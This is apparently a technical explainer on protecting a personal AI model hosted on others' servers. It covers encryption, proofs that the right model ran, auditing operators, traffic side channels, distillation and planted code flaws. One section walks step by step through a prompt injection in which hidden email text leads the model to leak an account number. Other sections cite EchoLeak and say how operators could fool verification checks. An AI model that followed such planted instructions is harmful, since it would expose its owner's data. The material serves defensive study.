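MPC suits hidden weights better. The owner can split them once, as in the worked example, and give each server its shares, which take up at least 16 GB. Ma and colleagues write that FuseFSS can work with shared weights, but they treat the weights as public unless they state otherwise, so their 10.6 seconds doesn't show how long the computation would take with hidden weights. Das and colleagues note that matrix multiplication takes more resources when the weights are shared.

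*Secure Transformer Inference Protocol* (2023) describes a system meant to hide both weights and prompts from a single server with much less overhead. It shuffles their values into a secret order instead of encrypting them. Das and colleagues report severe attacks on schemes of this kind, including one that recovered shuffled weights, so its protection is closer to the disguises in the previous section than to FHE.

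### Who can read the answer

Encryption keeps the server from reading the answer but doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. The server has the public key, so it can encrypt any answer and return it. It could also run a smaller model to save money. Jayashankar and colleagues therefore say that Cerium doesn't protect against dishonest results. Detecting them requires a separate proof that the server ran the computation correctly.

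The server's operator also sees the size of the input, the number of tokens generated and which model is running. The operator would therefore know when the owner had conversations and roughly how long they were, even without being able to read them.

A machine has to hold the decryption key. In a conversation this is the owner's laptop, and a thief who takes the key from it can decrypt every prompt the server recorded, as well as the model's weights if the owner encrypted them with the same key. The owner could split the key among several holders who decrypt jointly, but the machine that combined their replies would see the answer. MPC has no single key, but whoever receives all the shares of the answer can read it.

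This is harder when the model acts while its owner is away. Before the model can send an email or pay a bill, some machine has to turn the encrypted answer into a readable instruction. If the owner's laptop is off, another machine has to do this, and she again has to protect that machine from its operator.

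## Detecting a substituted or altered model

An operator may return wrong answers to save money. In *FlashProve-Next*, a design for proving which model produced a reply, Song (2026) lists ways a provider can cheat to save computing time, including running a smaller or older model, storing the weights with fewer bits, skipping layers, dropping earlier parts of the conversation, and resending an old answer to a similar question. If customers' personal models share a public base, a host could also load that base once and use it for everyone.

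Other operators may want to harm the owner, for instance by changing the account number when her model pays a bill. They may do all the computing they charge for and alter only a few words of the model's output.

Answer quality is a poor guide to whether a model has been substituted. In *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to score well with an automatic judge of answer quality. It scored 0.89, against 0.91 for a genuine 70-billion-parameter model. Human raters gave the small model 0.52 and the large one 0.88. The small model cost $0.10 per million tokens to run, and the large one $0.90. Checks that examine the computation instead of the text are more reliable.

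### Comparing answers from several nodes

The owner can send the same prompt to three nodes that are supposed to hold the same weights, with the same settings and random seed for choosing tokens, and accept the answer that at least two of them return. This triples the cost. It also fails if two operators cheat in the same way, even without conspiring. For example, two operators who download the same compressed copy to save money will outvote the honest one.

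A harder problem is that honest machines running the same model can produce different outputs, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from the left, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. Working from the right, it first gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101. GPUs add thousands of numbers at a time. In *Sable*, which presents a system for proving a model's output, Solberg (2026) explains that the order depends on the software and on how many requests the machine handles together. If two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, and one different token can change the rest of the output.

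Compressing a model changes its output in much the same way as running it on another make of GPU. Solberg found that an 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-32B, a public model, chose the same next token as the 16-bit original at 95.5% of positions. If the differences were independent, the two would produce identical text for 100 tokens only about 1% of the time. The owner would notice that the answers differed, but couldn't tell whether compression or the GPU was the cause.

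A network could require identical GPUs and software, but then one flaw would affect every node. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes an alternative for training, in which the machines compute with extra precision, round after each step, and share their rounding decisions. In tests on two models, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced exactly the same trained models, though the larger model had only 117 million parameters, about a seventieth of the example model's size.

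### Fingerprints of hidden states

A checker doesn't have to generate the answer again. TOPLOC, a method for checking rented GPUs, works on the finished text:

1. While answering, the node saves a compact record of the largest numbers in its hidden states, and sends it with the answer.
2. The checker gives the prompt and the finished answer to its own copy of the model. The model can read all the tokens at once, which is much faster than generating them one by one.
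3. The checker compares its hidden states with the record and allows for small differences.

Both machines process the same text, so a borderline choice of token no longer invalidates the comparison. In its designers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision with no false alarms, and the check was up to 100 times faster than the original run.

A dishonest operator can still cheat the method, because hidden states depend on the text and not on which model wrote it. The operator can write the answer with a cheap model, then run the real model over it once to make a valid record. To catch this, the checker must also test whether the real model would plausibly have chosen each token. Song regards an answer that passes such a test as legitimate, since a common way of speeding up models also has a small model draft text for a large one to check. That is reasonable when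 the operator only wants to save money, but a hostile operator could pick whichever plausible token suits them, such as "yes" where the real model was almost equally likely to answer "no".

Researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems also warn that statistical fingerprints can be fooled. Their alternative for open models, CommitLLM, requires the provider to commit to its computation and submit to later audits.

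### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Some networks accept an answer unless somebody challenges it. If the example model has 32 layers, a challenge could go like this:

1. The node publishes its answer with a hash of the hidden state after each layer, and puts down a deposit.
2. A challenger runs the same request, gets a different result and puts down a deposit too.
3. They compare their results after layer 16. If these match, the error lies in a later layer, and if not, in an earlier one. Five comparisons of this kind find the first layer where they disagree.
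4. They narrow the disagreement in the same way within that layer, until only one operation remains, such as a single matrix multiplication.
5. A referee carries out that operation. Whoever had the wrong result loses the deposit.

*Verde* (2025) applies this to training. The referee finds the first training step on which two machines disagree, then the first operation in that step on which they disagree. Checking only that operation, instead of the whole step, can reduce the referee's computation and communication by a factor of about 100.

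Rounding is a problem here too, because the hashes of two honest machines may already differ after the first layer. *TAO* (2025) therefore compares the numbers themselves and allows a margin of error for each type of operation. For the last operation, the referee checks whether the difference is within the largest error that the rules of computer arithmetic permit. If that limit is too loose to be useful, a committee votes based on errors seen in normal use. An attacker may still be able to hide small changes within the margins.

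Checking by dispute adds little work when nobody cheats, but at least one honest party has to rerun the requests, and the owner has to wait while they do. Chan and colleagues give seven days as the typical challenge period, which is too long for a conversation and for many payments.

### Proofs of inference

A node can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the owner that it computed an answer correctly, without revealing secret inputs such as the weights. Random tests let the owner check the proof with far less work than the node does.

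Suppose a node multiplies a matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), and its operator reports a result with the rows (2, 3) and (6, 7). The checker picks two random numbers, say (1, 5). Multiplying the second matrix by them gives (7, 5), and multiplying the first matrix by that gives (17, 41). The reported result multiplied by (1, 5) also gives (17, 41), so the result passes. If the operator had reported 8 instead of 7, the last number would have been 46 instead of 41, and the check would have failed. For large matrices, this check takes much less work than repeating the multiplication, and an operator who doesn't know the random numbers in advance has little chance of passing with a false result.

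A proof extends this kind of test to the whole model:

1. The model's owner publishes a commitment, a short value computed from the weights that matches no other weights.
2. The node runs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because a proof needs an exact rule for every rounding.
3. The node commits to its intermediate numbers, then hashes those commitments to get the random test values. The operator therefore can't choose the tests.
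4. The checker compares the proof with the published commitment, the prompt and the answer.

Anthropic released such a system, FlashProve, in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports its measurements, which the table compares with Solberg's for Sable.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token | Qwen2.5-32B |
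| Hardware | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Slowdown compared with ordinary use | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check on an ordinary processor | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights from the checker | Yes | No |

Proving has become much faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model. At FlashProve's speed, that would take about nine seconds. Proofs are still slow on ordinary processors, even for small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 526 seconds for 16 tokens with GPT-2 Large.

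Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. If the time grows in proportion to model size, the example model would need about 23 seconds for the same amount of text. The slowdown is much smaller than FHE's because the node works on readable data.

The whole-number version of the model is less accurate. Sable's whole-number model chose the same next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions, and scored 81.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, compared with the original's 83.2%. The node also has to write the answer with this version, or the proof will usually fail. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. FlashProve can apply a looser rule, but passing it does not establish how the text was produced.

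FlashProve wouldn't yet suit the example model. According to Infobae, it handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, works only with mixture-of-experts models, and requires the model to choose tokens without randomness. Sable supports conventional models, contexts of up to 16,384 tokens, and random token selection.

### Checking only a sample

A node can save most of the proving time by committing to its whole computation and proving only a random part. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) describe this method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. The node arranges its intermediate numbers in a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top value fixes every entry. It then reveals the numbers along randomly chosen paths through the model. With Llama 2 7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12 milliseconds. zkLLM, an earlier zero-knowledge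 system, needed 388 seconds to prove and 2.4 seconds to check on the same model. However, each proof in the faster method reveals some of the model's weights.

If a cheat changes a fraction f of the computation, k independent samples catch it with this probability:

1 − (1 − f)^k

Substituting a different model changes nearly every number, so a few samples are enough to detect it. If an alteration changes only 1% of the numbers, 100 samples catch it 63% of the time.

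Song's design also uses samples, but avoids the whole-number version by proving that each sampled step is within normal rounding error. By default, it guarantees detection only when at least half of the computation or half of the answer's tokens break the rules. Lowering that threshold to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the answer by a provider who has done all the computing, which are the changes an attacker would make to redirect a payment.

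### Random audits and deposits

A network can also check only some requests and punish operators it catches. Suppose that it checks a fraction q of requests, that cheating saves the operator g each time, and that an operator caught cheating loses a deposit s. On average, each dishonest answer earns

(1 − q) × g − q × s

An operator loses money on average by cheating when the deposit s is greater than (1 − q)g/q, where q is the fraction of requests the network checks and g is the amount the operator saves by cheating on one request. If the network checks 2% of requests, the deposit must exceed 0.98g ÷ 0.02 = 49g. That is also the average amount an operator who always cheats would save before the first check.

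At the prices Chan and colleagues give, replacing the large model with the small one saves $0.80 per million tokens, or 0.08 cents on a 1,000-token answer. In theory, a deposit of 4 cents would be enough to deter this. The deposit has to be larger if checks miss some substitutions or if their results arrive late, since the operator can keep cheating in the meantime. If half of the substituted answers pass when checked, the deposit must exceed 99 times the saving per answer, or about 8 cents. False alarms limit how strict the checks can be. A node that handles 100,000 requests faces about 2,000 checks, so a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 would cost an honest operator about two deposits.

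The calculation doesn't work when the attacker wants to cause harm. An operator who can steal $10,000 by altering one payment has a 98% chance of avoiding the check, so deterring the theft would take a deposit of more than $490,000. An attacker who wants to hurt the owner for other reasons may not care about losing the deposit. Random audits therefore deter operators who cheat routinely to save money, but the owner should have every important payment checked before it goes out.

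### Optimistic TEE-Rollups

Chan and colleagues combine attestation with later challenges. The owner gets her answer immediately, and others can still catch an operator who has broken the TEE. In their design:

1. The owner encrypts her prompt so that only the TEE can read it.
2. The TEE runs the model and signs a quote that contains hashes of the prompt and the answer. The node publishes the quote and the answer.
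3. The owner checks the quote and provisionally accepts the answer, after about half a second.
4. A smart contract makes a random draw for each batch of requests. In about 1% of batches, it demands a zero-knowledge proof for one request.
5. In the other batches, anyone may run a request again and dispute the answer. The dispute narrows to one layer, then to one matrix multiplication.

The paper's speed results are simulations based on NVIDIA's published figures for confidential GPUs. Chan and colleagues estimated transaction fees on a test copy of Ethereum. They state an average delay of 0.8 seconds and a cost of 7 cents per request, but their formulas give much higher figures if the contract demands proofs for 1% of requests. They estimate that a proof for a 7-billion-parameter model takes more than 1,200 seconds, so the proofs alone would add more than 12 seconds to the average delay. They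 also estimate that verifying a proof on the blockchain costs $45, which would add 45 cents to the average cost per request.

Large batches would lower the average delay and cost, because the contract demands at most one proof per batch, but they would also weaken the check. With 100 requests in a batch, each request has a one in 10,000 chance of needing a proof, so without other checks the deposit would have to exceed 9,999g.

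A more basic flaw in the challenges is that an outsider has to rerun a request to find an error, but only the TEE can read the prompt. The plan also has the node publish the answers, which would expose a personal model's conversations. Publishing the prompts too would let the challenges work, but the network would then suit only people who don't need their conversations kept private.

### Checking a private model

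Anyone who reruns a request to check it needs the model's weights. Fingerprints, disputes and comparisons between nodes therefore suit open models, whose weights anyone can download. With a private model, any outside checker could steal the weights. Song adds that the checker also needs the full prompt and the random seed, and so could read the conversation.

The owner can avoid this by doing the checking herself. She has the original 16 GB file, and comparing fingerprints takes much less computing than generating answers, so her own computer could check a sample overnight. The node would have to send her the complete prompt, including any letters the model took from its stored memory. If the operator had added an instruction and left it out of that record, the hidden states wouldn't match.

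Proofs also suit a private model if only the owner sees them. Solberg warns that about 20,000 of Sable's proofs would reveal the weights, but the owner already has those. The owner can also compute the commitment from her own file, whereas Ticong notes that customers of a commercial service must get it from a trusted party. The owner would need a new commitment whenever she approved new weights.

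Even a zero-knowledge proof hides the weights only from the checker. The machine that makes the proof has to read them, so the owner still needs a TEE to prevent theft. The proof is still useful alongside the TEE, because an operator who has stolen an attestation key can use it to forge a quote but not a proof.

Attestation can verify the weights without rerunning the model. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in TEEs, has a system called Modelwrap that ties the server to a public commitment to the weights. The customer's software checks this with each request. The owner of the example model could put the hash of her weights in the compose file and have her program reject any others. This adds almost no overhead, but it relies on the same hardware as the rest of the attestation.

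An owner who already accepts the slowdown of MPC or FHE may be able to add checking with little extra overhead. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes protocols that work with either method, although the possible attacks differ between the two.

Timing matters most when the model acts for her. FlashProve makes its proofs after the reply, so an altered answer can arrive before anyone detects it, according to Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026). In the benchmark, a batch of 24 proofs took 223 seconds, according to Solberg. That is too slow for conversation but fast enough for paying most bills. If the members of her key service sign payments jointly, they can wait to sign until the proof has passed.

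## Attacks that work on an intact runtime

A payment the owner never wanted can still pass every check. Even if the hardware is sound, the keys are safe, and the approved model computes every answer correctly, an attacker can exploit the documents the model reads, the owner's devices, the pattern of her network traffic, or a mistake in the approved code.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its owner's request and the documents it has to read as one sequence of tokens. Training teaches it to give the owner's words priority, but nothing in the computation enforces this. A stranger can therefore write instructions into an email or web page and hope that the model follows them, which is called prompt injection. In the example, it could work like this:

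1. A stranger sends the owner an email containing a sentence in white text on a white background. It asks the reader to open a certain web address with the account number from the latest bank letter added at the end.
2. The owner asks her model to summarise the day's mail.
3. The model reads the hidden sentence, finds the bank letter in its stored memory, and opens the address.
4. The stranger's web server records the account number.

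The quote stays correct throughout because it covers the programs on the machine, not the text they process. A proof of inference would also pass, since the approved model did produce that output from that prompt.

In June 2025 the security group Aim Labs disclosed an attack of this kind, EchoLeak, on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A single email could make the assistant send out data from its user's files without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

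Attestation can support a defence that doesn't depend on the model recognising the trick. The owner can add a small program to her compose file that lets the model contact only addresses on a list. This would block step 3, and the host operator can't remove the program without changing the measurements. It wouldn't stop the model emailing the account number to the stranger, so she should also have to confirm any message to a new recipient. The members of her key service could apply the same rule to payments. These limits would make her model less independent, but a hidden sentence could do much less damage.

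### An attacker who appears to be the owner

Confirmations protect the owner only while she controls the device she uses to give them. The runtime can't distinguish her from someone who has her login or is using her unlocked laptop. Such an intruder can ask the model for its stored memory over a properly attested connection.

Her laptop also checks the quotes. Malicious software on it could skip that check and send her prompts to another server, or copy them as she types. If the laptop also holds her wallet's private key, whoever controls the software can approve a program that steals the weights.

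The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes a group that attacked the accounts and devices of Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats. Its methods resembled those of the Russia-linked hackers Midnight Blizzard. The group used phishing (messages that trick people into giving up access), hijacked hotel Wi-Fi and took over WhatsApp accounts, with AI helping at nearly every stage. It also built a system that detected when security software had flagged its malware and rewrote the code until it was no longer flagged. Such a group is less likely to target a private person, but automation reduces the work per victim.

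A physical security key that she has to touch at login stops a thief who has only her password, but not malware that waits until she has logged in. She can limit the damage by giving each device only the permissions it needs. She could let her phone ask questions but not export the stored memory, and keep her wallet key on a device that she uses for nothing else.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

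An eavesdropper can learn something about a conversation without breaking into any device. Most services stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. TLS encrypts each message but adds only a fixed number of bytes to its length. If it adds 30 bytes, "no" is sent as 32 bytes and "certainly" as 39. The owner's internet provider, anyone monitoring her Wi-Fi and the host operator can record these sizes and the pauses between messages.

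In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether such recordings reveal the topic of a conversation. They sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic. On a scale where 100% means finding every target conversation without a false alarm, the best classifier scored above 98% for 17 of the models and 97.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is close to the example model.

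The researchers also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. This projection is fragile because if an eavesdropper caught 20% of the targets but also wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 10,000, only about 17% of the flagged conversations would be about the topic. The researchers had at most 11,716 ordinary questions to test on, so they could hardly measure an error rate that low. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), the company's own account of the research, acknowledges that the amount and variety of data limit these estimates.

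McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was both highly vulnerable and hard to protect:

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Inserting fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

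Sending tokens in groups worked much better for most of the other models tested. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, while some other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length, and Mistral does something similar. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its service too small to matter in practice.

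That seems too optimistic for services in general. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a language model and found full defences in only one. Its attack tries to reconstruct the conversation. The attacker first uses the same application as the victim and records many conversations with their traffic. The attacker then uses their own language model to generate text that fits the victim's traffic, guided by the most similar recordings. On medical and legal applications, the attack recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation.

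A personal model is harder to attack this way because a stranger can't use it to collect examples. The stranger could record a public model built on the same base model, but its answers would differ from the personal model's, which draw on the owner's letters.

Broader facts are easier to learn. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters, the size range of many personal models. From the traffic alone, their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. It identified the kind of request, such as summarising or writing code, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with 17% for random guessing among the six kinds. When several AI agents worked together, it identified which of ten kinds of task they were doing with up to 90.7% accuracy. In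 each case the classifier chose from a list it had trained on, so a real eavesdropper would have a harder job.

Stored memory may also leak. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* collects several side-channel studies. In one, an attack extracted confidential stored text that a model used for its predictions, at more than 25 tokens per second.

The owner of a personal model controls both ends of the connection, so she can choose a stronger defence than most companies offer. Her runtime can finish the whole answer, pad it to a fixed size and send it at once. An answer of 130 tokens is about 600 bytes, so padding every answer to 4,000 bytes would hardly affect her connection. If her GPU produces 50 tokens per second, she waits 2.6 seconds for a 130-token answer. An observer can still estimate the answer's length from the wait unless the runtime also delays short answers. Microsoft also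 recommends turning off streaming, as well as using a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the traffic pattern from observers on the local Wi-Fi but not from the host operator.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Anyone who can query a model can train an imitation of it. They send many prompts, save the answers, and train another model to respond the same way. This is called distillation, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

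In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. It attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful training material. Resellers helped by spreading requests over many accounts and mixing them with ordinary customers' traffic. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

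Later campaigns were larger. Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators linked to Alibaba, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare. For May to July, it put Alibaba's total at more than 151 million, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, The Straits Times reports. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together. Both figures come from one company's accusations against its competitors, and China has rejected such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

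OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar campaign that began in early July against the company's own models. The operators manipulated the models into revealing reasoning that OpenAI normally keeps hidden. The report stresses that they broke no encryption and compromised no database. A TEE would not have helped, because the models were answering requests as usual.

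In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data imitators collected by 90% to 99%. If Alibaba's total fell by 99%, about 1.5 million exchanges would remain, ten times as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. According to Tom's Hardware, some imitators buy records of other people's conversations instead of querying the model themselves.

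The owner of a personal model has much less to fear from this. If only she can log in, an imitator has to steal her access first, and could then ask for her stored memory directly. The model's general abilities come from a public base model that anyone can download. She is more exposed if relatives or customers can also query it. With a limit of 100 questions a day for each person, one person would need more than four years to match DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges. But imitating her writing style would probably take far fewer examples, so keeping private letters out of the version that other people use is better protection.

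### Flaws in approved code

Attestation confirms that a machine is running the approved program, but that program may contain mistakes. For example, Dstack's firmware had the right measurements while still using a configuration that trusted the hypervisor.

Someone may also have planted the flaw. In 2024 a contributor to XZ Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include, hid a back door in two official releases after earning the project's trust over about two years. A developer discovered it by chance while investigating why remote logins had become half a second slower. If the owner had approved a system image containing one of those releases, her quotes would still have matched the approved image. A reproducible build from the same release could also have contained the back door.

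AI can help both attackers and defenders find flaws. Defenders can search code before they approve it, but attackers can search the same published code and need only one flaw that the defenders missed. Fixing a flaw takes longer in an attested system, because someone has to approve the new measurements and withdraw the old ones, and a timelock can delay both steps.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues for proving that vulnerabilities are absent instead of racing to repair them. This is called formal verification, and Galois sells it as a service. It involves stating a requirement precisely and then proving mathematically that the program always meets it. Until recently, this took so much expert time that few projects attempted it. The proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

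Language models now write such proofs. Their tendency to make things up does little harm here because, as Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, a separate program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. People need to trust only the checker, which is small.

However, each proof covers only a limited claim. For example, a proof might show that a decompression library can't crash with a memory error as long as the program using it runs one task at a time and the input stays below a set size. The library could still crash on a larger input, or in a program that runs several tasks at once.

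A program can be free of memory errors and still be written to send the weights to a thief. A proof also depends on its assumptions about the rest of the machine. If it assumes that the host's hardware tables are trustworthy, it doesn't rule out BadAML, the attack that hid programs in those tables.

Despite these limits, a proof rules out one kind of error for every input it covers, whereas a search for flaws can miss some. Proofs would be most useful for small programs that many owners rely on, such as the one that checks quotes for the key service. Even there, the requirements have to be right. The auditors found that dstack's checker ignored revoked certificates, and a proof would have exposed this only if the requirements had mentioned revocation.

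### Running the model at home

An owner with a suitable computer can run the model herself instead of relying on a host operator. She no longer needs attestation quotes from a stranger's machine, and her prompts don't cross the internet unless she is away from home. Hidden instructions, malware and flawed code are still threats, and she becomes responsible for guarding the machine.

The computer can also leak information through the faint electromagnetic signals its processor gives off. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (October 2026), Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues recorded these signals from a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B. They placed a magnetic probe on the underside of the board, at the processor.

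The researchers targeted the last step in producing a token, when the model multiplies its final hidden state by a large table to score every candidate for the next token. Different hidden states produce slightly different signals. The researchers made about 2,400 recordings for each of 50 words related to health and privacy, and turned each recording into an image of its frequencies over time. They trained image-recognition networks on most of the images and tested them on the rest. One network predicted the word directly, and another estimated the hidden state, which the researchers multiplied by the public model's table to rank all 128,256 tokens.

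| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Name the generated word, from the 50 known words | 97.2% |
| Rank a known word first among all tokens | 94.3% |
| Rank an unfamiliar word among the top 100 tokens | 67.0% |
| Recover the key word in the user's prompt | 88.7% |

The attack is still far from recovering the exact text of ordinary conversations. The version that put 67% of unfamiliar words in the top 100 never put the right word in the top five, though it would often reveal the subject of a conversation. The result for prompts is also limited, because every test prompt asked the model to say "hello" and one other word.

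Alhalawani and colleagues also made the attack easier by fixing the processor's speed and using a signal from the device to line up the recordings. They expect that an attacker could succeed without this help. They did not test a GPU, which would probably be harder to attack. An attacker would also need to place a probe right next to the processor, and someone with that access could steal the computer or hide a camera near the screen. The attack is a greater concern for devices in public places. Metal shielding would weaken the signal, and doing the multiplications in random order would make recordings harder to compare.

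Other programs on a home computer are a more likely source of leaks. Alhalawani and colleagues cite an attack in which a program monitored a language model's use of the processor's cache, its small, fast memory, and recovered up to 40% of English text. This matters mainly when the program can't read the owner's files or screen, since malware with full access has easier ways to steal a conversation.

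Burglary is the simplest threat. Disk encryption protects the 16 GB of weights if the computer is off and needs a password to start. If it starts without one, so that the model can recover from a power cut while the owner is away, a thief only has to plug it in. The five-member key service could also supply the disk key at each start, and the owner could tell the members to refuse as soon as she noticed the theft. The thief would then have to restart the computer before she told them to refuse, or keep it powered while carrying it away.
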